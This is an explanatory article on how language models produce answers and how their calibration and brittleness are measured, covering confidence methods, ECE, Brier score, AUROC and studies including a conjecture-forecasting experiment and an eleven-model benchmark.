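# Calibration and brittleness in large language models

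## What reliability means for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Reliability is how far people can depend on the model's behaviour, which differs from how often it is right on average. It depends largely on calibration and brittleness. Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model is brittle if a small change to the input that shouldn't matter, such as a typo or a paraphrase, changes the output a lot. A model can do well in an exam and still be brittle and poorly calibrated.

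### From text to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) illustrate why with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Split into characters, it is a sequence of 36 symbols, which is long for so little text. Split into words, it has only 7, but a vocabulary of whole words has to be very large and still lacks new words. Developers therefore keep common words whole, break rarer ones into parts such as "pre" and "ing", and include single characters so that the vocabulary covers any string. How finely words are split varies by language. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

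Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network. The network replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the list at one position with the lists at earlier positions, converts the strength of each match into a weight, and uses these weights to blend in information from the earlier positions. The numbers at the last position therefore come to depend on the whole text so far. A final matrix multiplication converts them into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), so it produces 128,000 logits at each step.

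Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with four candidates for the word after "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

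The program that runs the model then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about one time in three. Sampling is more common because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27, barely above the other candidates. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a special end token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

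With sampling, a model can answer the same question differently from run to run. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models still vary at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy and should be deterministic. The 0.44 in the example is the estimated probability that "all" comes next in the text, not that a statement is true. A correct answer can usually be phrased in several ways, which divide the probability among them, so converting token probabilities into a confidence in the answer takes a further step.

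### Pretraining and post-training

Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers inside it. In pretraining, the network goes through a large amount of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and computes probabilities for the next token at every position. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.8 if the example text continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to lower the average penalty.

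Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If it receives a quiz question, it may well produce another quiz question, since that is what tends to come next in its training data (the example is from *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 book on post-training). Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses and a judgement, usually a person's, of which is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a sum or code that has to pass tests. Developers rely on this last method for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

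Supervised fine-tuning keeps the penalty used in pretraining and changes only the training text. Preference tuning replaces that penalty with a different target, and the answers raters prefer may not be true. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a pair of answers from a preference data set on whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer is false, but it only had to be better than the other one to be chosen.

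### Accuracy and reliability

Finished models are usually tested for accuracy. Testers take questions with known answers, ideally ones absent from the training data, and measure the share the model gets right. MMLU, a widely used set, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Because the score is an average, it does not show which questions the model got wrong, whether anything distinguished the wrong answers from the right ones, or whether the model would still have answered correctly if the questions had been worded differently.

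People can often judge how far to trust a human expert's answer by considering how hard the question is. This works poorly with language models. In *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, Moros Daval (2025) notes that they solve hard tasks while making errors on easier ones, and that they seldom decline to answer even when uncertain.

Four imaginary systems illustrate the difference between accuracy and reliability. Each answers the same 100 questions, gets 80 right and gives a confidence for every answer. Each is more confident in one half of its answers, of which 49 are right, than in the other half, of which 31 are right. A tester then rewords all 100 questions without changing their meaning, and every system again gets 80 right. Two of the systems are stable and get the same 80 right as before. The other two are brittle. In each, 15 answers change from right to wrong and 15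 from wrong to right, all in the less confident half. That makes 30 flips, where a flip is a question answered correctly under one wording and incorrectly under an equivalent one.

| System | Confidence, upper half (49 of 50 right) | Confidence, lower half (31 of 50 right) | Right under both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated and stable | 98% | 62% | 80 |
| Calibrated and brittle | 98% | 62% | 65 |
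| Overconfident and stable | 99% | 95% | 80 |
| Overconfident and brittle | 99% | 95% | 65 |

A user of the calibrated, stable system can act on the 50 answers marked 98%, expecting one mistake, and check the 50 marked 62%, which contain the other 19. Since rewording a question changes nothing, the user needs to check each one only once.

The same division of labour works with a calibrated but brittle system, because low confidence still indicates which answers are more likely to be wrong. But each new wording of a question needs its own check. An insurer who has confirmed the system's answer to "Does this policy cover flooding?" has learned little about how it will answer "Am I insured against floods?", and two customers with the same policy may get opposite advice. Such a system is better suited to one-off questions than to rules that must apply equally to everyone.

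The overconfident, stable system does its harm early. Someone who accepts every answer given at 95% confidence or above, expecting at most 5 in 100 to be wrong, gets 20 wrong answers. But the system's errors are consistent. A user who checks a hundred of its answers will find that those given at 95% confidence are right 62% of the time, and can read 95% as 62% from then on. If the same questions recur, the user can also list the 20 that the system gets wrong and give them to a person.

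That list is nearly useless for the overconfident, brittle system. After a rewording, the system gets 15 of the 20 listed questions right but makes 15 new errors elsewhere, each with 95% confidence. Reinterpreting the stated confidence still helps, but only while new wordings resemble those in the marked sample. A user who has not done that work can safely use the system only where something else catches its errors, such as an editor who reads every draft or a test that checks code before it is used.

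Calibration alone would not have been enough for any of this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary agent, a language model that acts by calling other programs, that reviews code and attaches a confidence of about 70% to every verdict. If 70% of the verdicts are right, the agent is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which verdicts to trust. It lacks discrimination, the tendency of right answers to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. All four imaginary systems have it, which is why marking a sample can make an overconfident one usable.

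Higher accuracy limits both overconfidence and instability, but only on the kinds of question and wording tested. If a model is 80% accurate under each of two wordings, its mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by up to 20 points, and up to 40 questions in 100 can flip between right and wrong when the wording changes. At 99% accuracy, those limits fall to 1 point and 2 questions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would be stable and justified in being certain, but say that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Even at 99% accuracy, a service that handles a million questions a day gives 10,000 wrong answers daily, and its users would still want to be able to identify them.

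### A wider scheme, borrowed from safety engineering

Calibration and brittleness are parts of a larger picture. Rabanser and colleagues went through the practice of industries in which failures can kill, among them aviation, nuclear power and car making, and found four demands that recur under various names:

- Consistency means repeatable behaviour under the same conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires software critical to flight to execute deterministically.
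- Robustness means that performance declines gradually, and does not collapse, when conditions depart from normal. Aircraft sensors have to pass tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.
- Predictability means that failures come where people expect them. The US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail.
- Safety means a limit on the harm when something does fail. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

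They then turn these demands into twelve measures for agents. Predictability includes calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, a single number that reflects both. Robustness includes sensitivity to wording and tolerance of broken tools and changed data formats. Run-to-run variation falls under consistency because the input stays the same. Separating it from sensitivity to wording is useful because an answer that changes after a rewording might have changed anyway, which can only be checked by running the original wording repeatedly. They leave safety out of the overall score because one disaster among 99 harmless runs would barely lower the average.

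*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) scored calibration and robustness side by side before this scheme did. It tested 30 models of that time on 16 core tasks and measured both properties alongside accuracy wherever possible. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, so measuring accuracy could not replace measuring calibration. To test robustness, HELM made mild changes to the inputs, such as misspellings and altered capitals, and scored each item by the worst result across its variants. One model, TNLG v2, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories. Some of a drop like that comes from the worst-case scoring itself. The brittle systems above score 80 under either wording, but would score 65 under this rule. The models HELM tested are long out of date, but the difference between an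 average and a worst case applies to any model.

Rabanser and colleagues call their division of reliability into four parts a "working operationalization" and say that other decompositions are possible. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. That definition requires an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of conditions, and in their view agents so far have none of these. For instance, an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it may meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, count accuracy as a component of reliability. Keeping accuracy separate is more useful for comparing systems with equal scores, because the four imaginary systems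 differ only in other ways. A higher reliability score is not always better, since someone who uses a model to brainstorm wants its answers to vary.

The variation considered here is ordinary variation in prompts, such as typos, paraphrases and format changes made without malicious intent. Deliberate attack is a separate problem, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude it from their measures. Liang and colleagues also left it out of their tests, because finding an input that breaks a system takes many queries, each adapted to the last result. A model that handles every common misspelling may still fail on a prompt designed to make it fail, so low brittleness to ordinary variation is weak evidence of security.

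## How confidence is read from a model and how calibration is measured

Each of the four imaginary systems gave a confidence with every answer. A real model produces only logits and text, so a tester has to derive a confidence between 0 and 1 from one or the other. Testers commonly use four methods, each of which gives the probability of a different event. Their results for the same question can therefore differ widely, and a claim that a model is overconfident is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

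### Four kinds of confidence

The token probability of an answer is the probability that the model writes exactly that string after the text it has received. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each below 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Many testers correct for this by taking the geometric mean, which for n tokens is the nth root of the product. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is true of only some tasks.

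Stated confidence is a number the model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right. In an example from *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answers "What is 952 − 55?" with 897 and adds "61%". The method works with any model that writes text, including commercial ones whose developers don't reveal token probabilities. But the model generates "61%" in the same way as any other text, so the number may have little to do with how often such answers are right. Lin and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3 on examples in which the number was its actual success rate on that type of arithmetic problem. Even then, it seemed to write only percentages from the training examples.

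P(True) is the probability that a model labels a given answer as true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, obtained it with a second prompt that repeats a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, adds a proposed answer, and offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability of "(A)" is P(True). This is also a token probability, but it doesn't shrink just because the proposed answer is long, since the label has a short, fixed form. When the prompt contained no solved examples, P(True) tended to lie near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. On short-answer tasks, listing several of the model's own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

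To measure agreement, the tester asks the model the same question several times, with sampling switched on, and counts how many replies match the answer. The matching share estimates the probability that the model would give that answer again. Because replies vary in wording, the tester needs a rule for deciding which ones match. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten replies per question and grouped two together if each implied the other in the context of the question. This rule can be too strict. It put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups as the launch date of a television service. Repetition also costs money, and Yang and colleagues warn that some confidence methods multiply the cost of an answer by 2 to 20 or more.

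| Kind of confidence | The event it is a probability of | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model writes exactly this string after this text | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The answer is right, according to the number in the reply | The reply |
| P(True) | The model picks "True" when shown this answer | Token probabilities and a second prompt |
| Agreement | The model gives an answer with the same meaning when asked again | Repeated samples and a matching rule |

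None of the four necessarily equals the actual chance that the answer is right. Testers can measure how close each one comes only by comparing it with how often the answers are right.

### Why they disagree on one question

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The token probability of "Paris" is only 0.5, but about nine samples in ten would name Paris, so agreement is about 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues summarise the spread with entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings, and they call the second value semantic entropy.

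This splitting can also change which answer a tester records. One common way to run a multiple-choice test is to compute the token probability of each listed option and take the highest as the model's choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, observe that unlisted phrasings compete with listed ones. If "computer" is an option but the model puts much of its probability on "PC", "computer" may lose to a worse option that has no synonyms. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this can't happen when the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30 and unlisted strings share the other 0.15, the runner-up would reach only 0.45 even if every unlisted string were a synonym of it. Kadavath and colleagues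 avoided the problem by printing the options with letters in the prompt, so that each possible answer was a single token.

Grouping by meaning doesn't help when a question has several right answers. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 to name any prime number below 208. A model that chose evenly among the 46 correct answers would always be right, yet each answer would have a token probability and an agreement of about 2%. A stated confidence or a P(True) near 100% would be correct. In their tests, token probability was far too low on questions with several right answers, and the confidence GPT-3 was trained to state did better. Token probability was the better measure on multiplication and division, where only one answer is right.

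Agreement can make a wrong answer look reliable when a model repeats the same mistake. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for errors that vary from run to run. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, in one reply and the wrong one, G12D, in the next. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and drew three more replies to each question. All three extra replies repeated the error for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight. The counts are tiny, but they show that full agreement can accompany a wrong answer.

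The token probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers from five small open models to questions from four data sets. They kept each answer fixed and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities in different contexts. The average was 0.149 when answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. Token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and data set with the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt. A tester could therefore report the same answers as underconfident or overconfident, depending on the context used. Part of the difference arises because an answer is more probable in the context that generated it. Kim and Kang recommend using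 that context to compute token probability if the model is to judge its own answers. Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request.

### Measuring calibration on 87 conjectures

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p that it gives,

Pr(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

where the bar means "given that". No single answer can confirm or refute this, since it is right or wrong whatever confidence came with it. Testers need many answers, and their measures differ in how they combine them.

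*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra compiled 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes using differential equations, on 12 August 2026. Half were little known and half moderately well known. The model was asked to list only problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, by proof or by counterexample, and it stated a probability for each. These probabilities express confidence in a future attempt rather than in an answer already given. Instances of the same model then worked on all 100 problems until 1 September, with access to the literature and to computing tools. The team had every solution written out in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean's library lacks the geometry needed for some of the harder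 results, so those proofs assume certain geometric facts.

An audit removed 13 problems, eight because they had been solved before the model made its forecasts and five because they were badly formulated. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its mean forecast was 61.7%, equivalent to about 54 successes.

The simplest measure is overconfidence, the mean confidence minus the accuracy:

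overconfidence = 0.617 − 0.103 ≈ 0.51

A negative result would mean underconfidence. To compute the expected calibration error, or ECE, the tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, usually called bins, and compares confidence with accuracy in each one:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |confₖ − accₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, and confₖ and accₖ the mean confidence and the accuracy in that bin. The vertical lines remove the minus sign from negative gaps. Khaitan and colleagues used five bins:

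| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Success rate | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

Before rounding, the last column adds up to 0.513. ECE equals overconfidence here because the forecasts were too high in every bin. In general the two differ, and ECE doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports both.

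The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A forecast of 85% costs 0.02 if the model solves the problem and 0.72 if it doesn't. The 87 forecasts averaged 0.351. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the model's forecasts were worse than a refusal to distinguish success from failure at all. Saying 10.3% every time would have scored 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.093, though nobody could have known that figure in advance.

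The score can be split up to see where the loss came from. With a for overall accuracy, and treating all forecasts in a bin as equal to their mean,

Brier ≈ Σₖ (nₖ / N)(confₖ − accₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / N)(accₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

For the conjectures this is 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350, very close to the published score. Most of it is the penalty for miscalibration, 0.267. The 0.010 is credit for putting problems with different success rates into different bins, and the 0.093 depends only on how many problems the model solved. Replacing each forecast afterwards with the success rate in its bin would have lowered the score to 0.083, only slightly better than the 0.093 from always forecasting 10.3%.

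Discrimination requires another measure, AUROC. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is an equivalent definition that needs no curve. Take every possible pair of one success and one failure, and count how often the success had the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A score of 1 means that every success ranks above every failure, and random numbers would score 0.5 on average. Nine successes and 78 failures make 702 pairs. The table allows a rough calculation if forecasts in the same bin count as ties, each worth half a pair. Each of the three successes in the 80–89% bin ranks above the 72 failures in lower bins and ties with 5, which makes 74.5 pairs. Adding the other successes gives 507.5 of the 702 pairs, a score of 0.72. Khaitan and colleagues obtained 0.714 from the exact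 forecasts.

The forecasts were therefore far off as probabilities but still somewhat useful for choosing problems. Of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, the model solved 4, whereas 17 chosen at random would have included about 2 that it solved. A typical failure was to treat progress as a proof. For a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid, the model gave itself an 85% chance of success, but it only reduced the conjecture to two inequalities and could prove neither.

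### How far the conjecture study reaches

The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. With a success rate of 10%, this cutoff alone guaranteed a poor result, because the ECE would have been 0.397 even if the model had forecast 50%, the lowest value allowed, for every problem. Selection also tends to favour problems for which the forecast was too high. The ECE of 0.513 therefore applies only to problems the model selected, and its calibration on an ordinary mix of open problems remains unknown. The selected problems are still the relevant ones for someone who asks a model which problems are worth trying.

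The ranking result is less secure than the calibration result because it depends on nine successes that were not independent. One argument settled two related problems and another settled three, so the nine successes came from about six separate ideas. To allow for this, Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups of related problems, using a slightly larger set of 92 that kept the badly formulated ones. The 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance level of 0.5. They also did not establish that every problem received equal effort. If the model's instances worked longer on problems with high forecasts, that alone could have produced some of the ranking.

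Neither weakness accounts for the overconfidence. Success rates were below the forecasts in all five bins, and the audit made little difference, since ECE was 0.494 on the uncorrected list of 100, which had 13 apparent successes. However, the result comes from one model in one branch of mathematics. The forecasts also did not specify a fixed budget of time or computing, so "a 60% chance of solving this" had no exact meaning.

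### Where the measures mislead

A low ECE is easy to get without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The imaginary code reviewer that attaches 70% to every verdict has an ECE of 0 if 70% of its verdicts are right, and the same trick works on the conjectures:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 0.513 | 0.351 | 0.714 |
| Always 50% | 0.397 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
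| Always 10.3% | 0 | 0.093 | 0.5 |

The forecaster who always says 10.3% wins on ECE and the Brier score, but wouldn't help a mathematician decide which problem to spend a month on. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure whether they match the success rate. If ChatGPT had divided all its forecasts by six, their average would have been about the true success rate, but its AUROC would still have been 0.714.

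ECE can also be 0 when the confidences are wrong, because opposite errors cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 62% confidence and gets eight right, then gives ten more at 78% and gets six right. It is underconfident by 18 points in the first group and overconfident by 18 points in the second. If one bin covers everything from 60% to 80%, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, so ECE is 0. If the bin is split at 70%, ECE is 0.18. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) discusses a variant that compares each answer's own confidence with the accuracy in its bin. This variant is never lower than the usual ECE, and with the single bin it would be 0.08, which captures part of the error. When overconfidence is measured as mean confidence minus accuracy, errors can cancel across the whole test.

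In a small sample, the choice of bin boundaries can change the ECE considerably. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions using five bins. With ten bins, the ECE is 0.176 or 0.236, depending on whether a prediction at exactly 0.70 goes in the lower or upper bin. There is no standard choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Michael and colleagues used ten of equal width and added an eleventh for answers given at exactly 100%. Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 bins of equal width as the most popular version. The choice can matter much less in larger samples. Kim and Kang had at least 734 answers for each combination of model and data set, and changing the estimation method moved the difference between stated and token confidence by less than 0.03 on average.

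Small samples also push ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, it may well get six or eight right instead of seven. ECE counts either result as an error of 0.1, and because it ignores the sign, errors in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. The gap between confidence and accuracy in such a bin is on average 0.11 with ten answers and about 0.01 with a thousand. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions in each run and 15 bins, and ECE was routinely large even though the true error was zero. In the conjecture study, chance would produce an ECE of roughly 0.08 even if the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated and the problems were independent. That is far too little to account for the reported 0.513, but an ECE of 0.10 in a study of similar size would be very weak evidence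 of miscalibration.

The inflation matters most when people use ECE to choose between methods. Roelofs and colleagues compared three ways of adjusting the confidences of ten image classifiers after training. Standard ECE led to the same choice of adjustment as their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three of the ten. The researchers recommend bins with equal numbers of answers. Their own version of ECE uses as many of these bins as possible without accuracy falling from one bin to the next, and it led to the same choice as the best estimate for seven.

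The Brier score avoids bins, but it depends on how hard the questions are. If a model gets half the questions right, a constant forecast scores 0.25, so a score of 0.09 would be very good. On the conjectures, a constant forecast already scores 0.09. A Brier score is therefore informative only when compared with a(1 − a), the score of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy a, and we can learn little about two models by comparing their scores on different tests.

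AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. If a test combines very easy and very hard questions, a model can score well by giving the easy ones higher confidence, even if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones among questions of similar difficulty. Khaitan and colleagues checked for this, again on the set of 92, by splitting the problems into lesser-known and better-known ones. AUROC was 0.730 among the lesser-known problems, so the difference between the two groups doesn't explain the ranking. It was 0.167 among the better-known ones, but that group had only one success, so the figure means almost nothing.

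Since the measures reward different things, they can disagree about which kind of confidence is best. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash had an accuracy of 90.9%, and three of the methods compared as follows:

| Confidence from DeepSeek Flash | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.956 |
| P(True) | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.920 |
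| Agreement with three more replies | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.765 |

P(True) ranked the answers much better than agreement did, but its values were too low. They averaged 77.6%, and their Brier score was worse than the 0.083 for saying 90.9% every time. P(True) is therefore better for choosing the ten most doubtful answers for a person to check, but agreement is better as an estimate of probability. Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so their P(True) is a number that the model wrote when asked about its answer in a second request. Despite the shared name, it is closer to stated confidence than to the P(True) of Kadavath and colleagues.

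*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares the same three kinds of confidence using GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence did best on a measure of how many errors remain as a user discards the least confident answers. With only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance. Kim and Kang had far more data and found that, for the same answers, token probability could do worse or better than stated confidence depending on the prompt it was measured after. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token probability scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

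All of these measures depend on the answer key being correct. Models usually give high confidence to right answers that the key marks as wrong, so these answers look like overconfidence in the data. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that their automatic marking had rejected. Some were correct but worded differently from the key, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". In another case, the key wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, and the model had correctly said eight. After they corrected the marking and dropped one question with a disputed answer, accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude. Each model made fewer than ten real errors, so a handful of bad labels could have accounted for a third of the apparent errors. The marking rule can have a similar but larger effect. When Kim and Kang required an exact match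 with the key instead of accepting answers that contained it, measured accuracy fell by about 11 points, though the models' answers and stated confidences were unchanged.

Mistakes in the questions can also work in a model's favour. Two of the conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues excluded lacked a condition that the original problems had contained or implied, and ChatGPT had solved them as written by using the omission. One involved an equation with a parameter that the statement allowed to be 0, in which case the equation imposes no restriction. On the set of 92 problems, counting these two answers as successes would have lowered ECE from 0.517 to 0.495 and AUROC from 0.718 to 0.660.

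## How well calibrated current models are

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the image classifiers of the time tended to be overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large language models could be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt was formatted suitably. Most tests of later models have found overconfidence, but the gap between confidence and accuracy ranges from almost nothing to nearly 60 points, depending heavily on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

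### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan and tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier. Five were reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The other six, which they call chat models, included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. On multiple-choice questions, each model reasoned in writing and then stated a probability for every option. The researchers took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Over all the questions, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

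This average combines overconfidence on some questions with underconfidence on others. On 86 logic problems from the admission test for US law schools, the models were right 58.6% of the time and were overconfident. On science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, all the models except the small Llama 3.1 8B did very well and were underconfident. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. A test with more easy questions would have shown less overconfidence, and Michael and colleagues attribute part of the 9 points to the hard questions they included.

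In HaluEval, one of the six sets, the model sees a question with a supplied answer, which is false in about half the cases, and states how likely that answer is to be right. Overconfidence on this set means that the models overrated supplied answers rather than their own. The researchers kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which removed 144 of the 230 logic problems. If unusable replies were most common on the hardest problems, results on the remaining 86 may understate the models' overconfidence.

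For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, the researchers also recorded token probabilities. These tended to be higher than stated confidence, and their ECE was similar but usually slightly worse. The comparison is weak because the models had reasoned in writing first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, whether or not C is right.

### Guessing an age at death

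The sixth set, LifeEval, is the team's own and varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. The prompt gives a person's sex, an age the person has already reached, and a radius of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within that radius of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration supply the actual probability:

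p = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from g − r to g + r

Here g is the guess and r is the radius. Sᵢ is the probability that the person survives to age i, and qᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Suppose a man has reached 90, the model guesses 91 and the radius is 1 year. With illustrative death probabilities of 16%, 18% and 20% at ages 90, 91 and 92, the sum is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20, or about 0.45, so the correct stated confidence would be about 45%.

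Because LifeEval compares confidence with a known probability, luck doesn't inflate its ECE as it does on small ordinary tests. The task also has a known ceiling. Even someone who always made the best possible guess would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, and nearly all the models came close to that. They differed much more in calibration:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
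|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (chat) | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| Mean of 5 reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
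| Mean of 6 chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |

The slope shows how fast overconfidence grows as the best achievable probability falls. If a model's guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 0 means its confidence falls as fast as its chance of being right, and a slope of 1 means its confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3 was at that extreme. Its confidence averaged around 80% whether its answer had to be within 1 year of the correct one or within 20.

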